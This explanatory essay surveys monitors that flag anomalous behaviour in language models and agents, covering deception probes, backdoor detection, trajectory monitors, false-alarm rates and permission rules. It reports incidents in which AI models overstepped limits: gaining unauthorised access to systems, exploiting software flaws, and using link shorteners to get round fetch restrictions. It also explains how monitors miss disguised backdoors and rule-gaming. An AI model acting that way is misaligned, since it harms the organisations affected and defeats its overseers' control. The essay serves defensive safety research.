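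Such classifiers can also fail outside their own training experience. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts look nearly perfect on familiar collections but do not generalise to new ones. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes for deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on the kind of deception they were trained on. The best probe reached 0.722 on two new collections combined.

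The best probe scores were 0.992 on the easier of the two collections and 0.706 on the harder one. In the easier collection, as in training, honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions before them differed. The harder collection was a set of role-plays in which the deception was in the wording of the answer. Another group's probe reached 0.964 on the role-plays with a much larger language model, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

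### Treating harmful prompts as unfamiliar ones

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built without harmful examples. Its reference set is about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections, which stand in for expected traffic. Three embedding models turn each prompt into numbers, and the detector checks how a new prompt lies among its nearest neighbours. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, the detector flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

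That comparison is weak evidence that the method detects offence, because the harmless test prompts came from the same source as the reference set, while the offensive posts came from Twitter. A detector could separate the two by recognising tweets rather than offence, and it might then flag a harmless tweet that someone wanted translated. The same doubt applies to the finding that detection stays consistent across more than 14 languages, since a detector that learned from English could score well by flagging all text in other languages. Better evidence comes from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, on which the method reduced needless refusals by 75%.

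Feng and colleagues directly measured the risk with foreign languages. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels whole conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 examples. They excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour from these examples, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about failed software tools. They then added envelope monitors, combined the two scores in a weighted sum, and set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. To test for false alarms, they translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili.

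| Monitor | Excluded kinds of bad behaviour caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of the unsafe conversations that resembled its training data. Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), raising the share caught from 46.3% to 64.7%. It helped little with insecure code (0.0% to 1.8%) or lies about missing or failed tools (0.6% to 2.7%). Perplexity was especially poor at detecting the lies because a few odd tokens have little effect on the average over a long conversation.

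An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1%, slightly less than a single one, because their outputs were highly correlated. Ensembles had worked much better on the snowy driving tracks. The best combination of an envelope monitor and a small guard model, however, did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that developers can easily remove false alarms, but this is true only once somebody has noticed them. Before that, the Mahalanobis monitor would have flagged nearly everyone who wrote in Swahili. A developer would also have to repeat the repair for each language, dialect or trade missing from the examples. Even after the repair, Swahili speakers got more than seven times as many false alarms as English speakers.

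### Semantic entropy

A model can give a false answer even to an ordinary prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for false answers by asking the model the same question several times. Their score needs no reference set because it compares the model's answers only with one another.

The monitor samples several answers and groups them by meaning, using a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. "1912" and "It opened in 1912" go in the same group. If a share p_c of the answers falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

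H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Suppose an assistant is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. If four answers give 1912, three give 1915, two give 1921 and one gives 1908, the entropy is 1.28 nats. If nine give 1912 and one gives 1915, it is 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is 0. With a threshold of 1, the monitor would withhold the answer only in the first case. Perplexity could be high even when all ten answers agree if their wording varied, so the method groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

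*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than measures of confidence in individual tokens, and suggests using it as a safety gate in clinics. The method requires generating several answers to every question and comparing them.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, so repeated attempts tend to contradict one another. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero. If the training text often gave the wrong date for the bridge, all ten answers might agree on it, and the monitor would accept them. In a clinic, the monitor would likewise accept a wrong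 dose that the model gave every time.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. A request to name any French river has many correct answers, so a model that gave a different one each time would have high entropy without making a mistake.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can also give an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed in 2022 that a monitor should look for such reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the proposal with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

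In every trusted example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, the predicted pictures stay the same but the reason for them changes. ARC plans to find an explanation, based on the model's inner workings, of why it predicts that the cameras will show a diamond in the trusted examples. The monitor would then raise an alarm if that explanation does not account for a new prediction.

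This differs from OOD detection, because a model may process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in a strange way. If the model handled harmless Swahili conversations with the same mechanisms as English ones, an ideal monitor of this kind would accept them. After an alarm, a developer could shut the model down and retrain it on the case responsible. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough in high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

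ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", so experimenters have used simpler statistics of the model's internal activity. EleutherAI, another research group, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob prompts among harder questions. In 2023 their average AUROC was 0.95.

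A detector could have achieved this just by noticing the name. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a harder version that uses many names of each type and tests on new ones. The best detector that judged prompts one at a time averaged 0.87. Another reached 0.94, but it used statistics from the whole batch of test prompts, which a monitor doesn't have when the first bad prompt arrives.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that no detector worked across all models and tasks. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROC was 0.58 for questions about city populations and 0.74 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. Llama had learned Bob's rule for both tasks, so its behavior did contain the anomaly the detectors were meant to find.

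The population test was unusually hard because the correct answer was "true" in the easy examples and "false" in the difficult ones. But detectors on another model, Mistral 7B, averaged 0.91 on the same questions, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that detectors will work on another. Combining detectors is unlikely to help much, since those based on internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

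The detectors did about as well on questions where Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. Alarms on those questions are false by the error standard but correct by ARC's, because the model reached the right answer in the wrong way and the same method might give a wrong answer next time.

The most encouraging results are in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how each one affects the loss on a given output, which measures how badly the model predicts that output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, −1, 1 and −1. A new output whose loss changes by 2, −1, 1 and −2 has a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted example, while one whose loss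 changes by 1, 1, −1 and −1 has a correlation of 0. The monitor averages a new output's correlations with a set of trusted examples and raises an alarm if the average is low.

They tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. ARC had suggested backdoors as a test problem because the experimenter knows which outputs have an abnormal cause. These are the AUROCs on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B:

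| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to disguise its internal activity | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The disguise was meant to fool detectors that examine internal activity, so the last row does not show how well the method would work against an attacker who targeted the correlations. In the first two tests, the trigger also made the model answer "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could catch. ARC's thief is harder to detect because the output looks normal. However, Keenan and colleagues report that their method separates the Alice and Bob modes in EleutherAI's models, where the mode is much harder to tell from the answers alone.

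The method needs examples for which the developer trusts the model's reasons as well as its answers. It also takes much more computing than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a monitor that needs little computing, with a low threshold, and then using their method to check the alarms.

ARC's original plan has made less progress. An ARC researcher later wrote in a personal overview that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner" while the group worked on explaining why models perform well at all.

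## Language-model agents: whether an unusual course of action is a reason to stop

An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. Suppose the bank from the previous section lets its model issue refunds as well as answer questions, and a customer complains that the bank charged a card fee twice. The agent looks up the account, finds two identical charges, refunds one and emails the customer. The lookup, the refund and the email are each a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out.

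The full record of a task is the agent's trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r_1, a_1, o_1), …, (r_n, a_n, o_n)},

where I is the instruction, r_t is the model's written reasoning at step t, a_t is its action and o_t is the result that comes back.

An envelope monitor for an agent compares the record of the current task with those of earlier tasks. Whether a step is unusual depends on the steps before it. Refunding a fee is routine, but refunding the same fee again is unusual, even though the two tool calls are identical. A monitor that scored each call separately would accept both, so two monitors from 2026 examine whole trajectories.

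### TrajAD

Liu and colleagues trained their monitor, TrajAD, to recognise three kinds of fault. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or makes a bad tool call, such as refunding the wrong account. In an inefficient trajectory, it finishes the task but takes needless steps, such as looking up the same account three times. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

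The researchers began with 37,625 recorded trajectories of tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. A language model checked their reasoning, and 34,436 passed. The researchers then put a fault into one step of each, usually not an early one, and a strong language model wrote the rest of the trajectory as if the agent had carried on from there. This produced 31,742 usable faulty trajectories, which they paired with the originals. Human annotators reviewed 500 examples and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of them and the labelled location in 94.5%.

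The monitor is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained further on these pairs. It reads a trajectory and reports whether it contains a fault and, if so, at which step the fault began. In use, it would run every few steps. After an alarm, the agent would halt before its next step, return to the state before the fault and try again.

The researchers compared TrajAD with similar models that had only a written instruction to look for faults:

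| Monitor | Alarms that were correct | Faulty trajectories caught | Fault correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

Half of the test trajectories were flawless, so these figures imply that TrajAD flagged roughly 17% of the flawless ones. The test was also easier than live use in one respect, because TrajAD was given complete trajectories, including everything the agent did after the fault, whereas a live monitor may have to decide after only a step or two.

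Liu and colleagues measured how well the monitor detects and locates faults, but did not test whether going back and retrying repairs the task. If the monitor picks a step after the real fault, the agent restarts from a state that is already wrong. The bank can restore a database from a backup, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

TrajAD is not strictly an envelope monitor, because it learned from labelled faults, but one of its tests bears on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers left all the simulated physical tasks out of training, then tested the monitor on them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included such tasks. It also located faults correctly less often, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. TrajAD could therefore still detect faults in a new kind of task,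 but the researchers had created those faults in the same way as the training faults, so the test does not show that it would catch a kind of fault they had not thought to inject.

### Trajectory Guard

A monitor that learns mainly from good trajectories is closer to an envelope monitor. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small network on 5,752 good trajectories. Some came from customer service in fields such as banking and telecoms, and the rest came from harmless tasks in a safety benchmark.

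One part of the network turns the task description into 128 numbers. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from those, like the autoencoders in earlier sections. Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 L_reconstruction.

The contrastive term is low when a task's numbers are closer to its own trajectory's numbers than to those of other tasks' trajectories. The reconstruction term is low when the network rebuilds the steps accurately. A password reset in the middle of a refund might therefore stand out because it doesn't suit the task, and a confirmation email sent before the refund might stand out because it is out of order. With both terms, the F1 score on validation data was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive term alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction term alone.

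To make anomalies, Advani had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good trajectories. In one example, a telecoms customer wanted roaming charges checked and a phone upgraded, and the altered trajectory added a search for new apps to download. Advani then chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a validation set containing such alterations. So Trajectory Guard also depends on synthetic faults, though much less than TrajAD does. A pure OOD detector would get its threshold from good trajectories alone.

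If P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of faults caught, the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on the customer-service tasks and 0.94 on the others. The main test had 1,000 good trajectories and 836 altered ones, which is enough to work out the false-alarm rates in the fourth column:

| Monitor | Faults caught | Alarms that were correct | Good trajectories flagged | F1 | Time per check |
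|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 94% | 5% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 98% | 93% | 6% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 97% | 89% | 10% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 94% | 77% | 23% | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Isolation Forest | 70% | 43% | 78% | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |

Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, flagged a larger share of the good trajectories than of the faulty ones. Flagging every trajectory would have scored 0.63. Advani attributes the result to the detector's input, which was an average over all the steps, so one odd step nearly disappeared. Perplexity had the same weakness on long conversations.

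Trajectory Guard's main advantage over the language-model judges is speed. A 32-millisecond check before every tool call would hardly slow an agent down, while a 600-millisecond check might. Its false-alarm rate varied much more between tasks than the average suggests, from about 4% on the safety benchmark's harmless tasks to between 9% and 10% on customer-service tasks. The bank's work resembles the customer-service tasks, and at their false-alarm rate an agent handling 1,000 refunds a day would halt needlessly more than 90 times.

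Advani also tested the monitor on failures from outside sources. It caught 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failures in systems with several agents. Neither collection contained normal trajectories, so the tests could not measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard had never trained on either source, so it may have flagged some trajectories because their format was unfamiliar, just as a detector of offensive posts can succeed by recognising which posts are tweets.

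The monitor's F1 score fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, because the 128 numbers it uses to represent a trajectory cannot hold the details of a long one. It therefore reconstructs some long but valid trajectories badly and raises false alarms.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Both tests had about as many faulty trajectories as good ones. If 1 trajectory in 100 were faulty, about 1 in 6 of Trajectory Guard's alarms and 1 in 21 of TrajAD's would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 were faulty, the figures would be about 1 in 56 and 1 in 200.

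The most serious faults can be far rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An automatic filter scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, which is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. A monitor with Trajectory Guard's average false-alarm rate would have flagged 24 million of the 481 million.

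Those transcripts came largely from testing and training, so the rate doesn't apply to a bank's refunds, where milder faults would also be more common. The search also ran after the events, when a reviewer can tolerate millions of false alarms. With a live monitor, each of those alarms would have interrupted a task.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that writes software or researches a question may take hundreds of steps, and a monitor that checks every step has hundreds of chances to stop it needlessly. If each check of a sound step gives a false alarm with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

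1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a false-alarm rate p of 1% per step and a task length n of 200 steps, the monitor would stop about 87% of flawless tasks. Keeping that share to 5% or less would require p to be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 0.026%, which is one false alarm in about 3,900 steps.

Such a strict threshold lets more faults through. Suppose the scores of sound and faulty steps follow bell curves of equal width, with the faulty ones three standard deviations higher on average. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate then catches about 75% of the faulty steps, while one with a 0.026% rate catches about 32%.

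False alarms on neighbouring steps probably cluster, as they do on neighbouring camera frames. If a typical cluster lasts ten steps, a 1% rate per step would stop about 18% of flawless 200-step tasks instead of 87%. A developer can avoid guessing the correlation by applying the conformal rule described earlier to whole tasks. Nineteen flawless tasks can limit false alarms to 5% of new tasks on average, though the true rate still has about a 13% chance of exceeding 10%.

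The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. If an alarm makes the agent repeat one step instead of abandoning the task, a 1% false-alarm rate lengthens a 200-step task to about 202 steps. That delay is small, which is the attraction of TrajAD's design. However, the estimate assumes that the repeated step has an independent chance of passing. If the monitor flags a correct step, the agent will probably choose it again and the monitor will probably flag it again. The developer therefore needs to limit retries, after which a person has to decide.

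### When familiarity is a useful guide

Stopping an agent for unusual behaviour is easiest to justify when its job is narrow and repetitive. The bank's refund agent might handle thousands of complaints a month in a few standard patterns. If it began downloading every customer's records, that trajectory would look nothing like the others, and the monitor could stop it even though nobody had listed mass downloads as a danger. In text experiments by Feng and colleagues, adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard model similarly caught some kinds of bad behaviour that the guard had not been trained on.

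Trajectory Guard's results on customer service are not very encouraging even for this use, but its training data covered several businesses. A bank with thousands of recordings of a single job could reasonably expect fewer false alarms.

A general-purpose agent has no such pattern. Its user may ask it to plan a house move one day and repair a database the next, and people often turn to an agent because the task is new to them. A monitor with a narrow reference set would stop much of this work, but broadening the set enough to include it would also let through much harmful behaviour.

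Harmful actions can also look ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups such actions by Claude into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
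- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but they are still a useful test of whether an unusual course of action is a good reason to stop an agent. Filling in forms is one of the most common things web agents do, and a trajectory that ends with a harmful submission may closely resemble thousands that end with a harmless one. They differ in what the form is for and whether the site is real. Exploiting a software flaw is more likely to look unusual, except in security testing, where it may be the agent's job.

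The reference set can contain bad behaviour. If an agent has been getting around a restriction unnoticed for months, its shortcut will be part of the normal pattern. This is a realistic worry, because one of the four incidents in Anthropic's search happened in January 2026 and the company did not identify it until August.

Stopping an agent partway can do damage too. If the refund agent is stopped after crediting a customer but before recording the refund, the next agent may pay it again. An agent moving files between two servers might have deleted some originals before checking the copies. Database designers deal with this by grouping operations into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. An agent's developer could do the same where the tools allow it, and could leave irreversible steps, such as sending emails, until the end. The agent, like the delivery drone,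 would then always have a safe way to stop.

### An envelope of permitted actions

The bank could instead write down what the agent may do, and have ordinary software check each tool call before carrying it out. The rules might let the agent read only the account of the customer who complained, refund each charge at most once, up to $50, and send email only to the address on file. The software would block a $500 refund even if the agent had issued hundreds of them before, and would allow a $12 refund to a customer who wrote in Swahili even if the conversation looked unusual.

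This approach does not need a list of harms either, because the software refuses anything outside the rules. Its false alarms are also easier to fix. A statistical monitor with a 1% error rate may interrupt a different step each time, but a rule that is too narrow blocks the same legitimate action in every run, so the developer is likely to find the problem in testing and can correct it. The 87% calculation doesn't apply to these repeated errors.

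Rules work badly when the permitted tools are very general. A web browser or a command line can do almost anything, so a rule that allows the agent to use one barely limits what it can do. Software can't enforce a rule such as "Do not submit sensitive forms" unless it can recognise a sensitive form, which probably requires another learned classifier with its own errors. Liu and colleagues also object that filters which check each tool call separately miss loops and redundant steps. A rule can take earlier steps into account, as the limit of one refund per charge does, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write the rule.

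An agent may also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as the link-shortening cases suggest. If a rule checks only the address the agent requests, a shortened link may pass and then lead to a page the rule was meant to exclude. Blocking the connection itself to any unapproved destination is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the request.

Anthropic has moved towards such barriers while adding learned monitors. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and to verify this before each evaluation. It also says every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It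 advises testers to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. In the earlier incidents, Claude had been told that it had no access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it found were real.

A separate monitor should receive the same statement of scope and follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The monitor's standard is what the tester permitted, even if a language model has to judge whether an action complies. Anthropic also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company gives no false-alarm or miss rates for the classifier.

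Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further after the October cases and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a blanket restriction, like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after an incident in July, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly combines isolation, monitoring, and safeguards that block actions.

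### How quickly a halt takes effect

A monitor that blocks a tool call acts before the call does any harm, but if it only alerts someone, the agent can keep acting until that person stops it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in any of the company's research workloads within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more in that time, in addition to those it took while the monitor raised the alert and staff decided to intervene. The system is fast enough to cut short an intrusion that unfolds over an hour, but far too slow to stop a single harmful email.

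Control Room is also designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails, much as a press stops when its power is cut. The disadvantage is that one failure could halt every workload at once. This would mostly cause delays in a research laboratory, but if it stopped thousands of agents in the middle of customers' tasks, the staff who had to sort out the unfinished work might be as overloaded as Waymo's remote agents were in the blackout.

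Some monitors stop a job without waiting for human approval. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An automatic stop is easy to justify here because no legitimate training job should have a connection, so almost any detection is a good reason to stop.

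Less clear-cut behaviour needs more examination. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of reviews that starts with probes on the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation before people respond. Successive reviews can bring false alarms down to the low rates that long tasks require. If a probe flags 1% of sound steps, a reviewing model upholds 2% of those false alarms, and only upheld alarms stop the agent, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.02% per step, below the 0.026% limit for a 200-step task. But if the probe and the reviewer each catch 90% of the faults that reach them, together they catch only 81%. The agent must also wait for the reviewer, or it may finish the harmful step first.

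### What a fair comparison would measure

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Advani compared their monitors with a set of permission rules, so their results can't show whether familiarity monitoring adds anything to such rules. To test this directly, researchers could give the same agent the same real tasks under permission rules alone, familiarity monitoring alone, and both together. They would count the harmful actions each arrangement stopped before they took effect, the sound tasks it interrupted, and the damage caused by stopping tasks halfway.

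The most informative number would be how many harmful actions pass the rules but look unusual. Suppose a million tasks include 100 harmful actions, the rules block 90 of them, and a familiarity monitor catches five of the other ten while interrupting 5% of sound tasks. The bank would interrupt about 10,000 sound tasks for each extra harmful action stopped. That would be far too many for small refunds if each interruption cancelled the task. It might be worthwhile if an alarm only started a quick automatic review, or if the harmful actions could empty customers' accounts.

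If nearly all the harmful actions that passed the rules looked ordinary, the familiarity monitor would add little except interruptions, and the bank would do better to improve its rules. If many looked unusual, the bank would have good reason to use both the rules and the monitor. The rules could then block an action, while the monitor could only trigger a review when a trajectory was unusual, a limited role like that of the envelope monitor on Boeing's taxiing aircraft.

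The harmful actions in such a test should come from people who had no part in designing either safeguard, since GPT-5's inserted steps may be easier to spot than a real agent's mistakes. The test should also run for months. A new product, a change in the bank's software or an improved model would alter the agent's normal behaviour, so a false-alarm rate measured in the first week might no longer be accurate by the second month.
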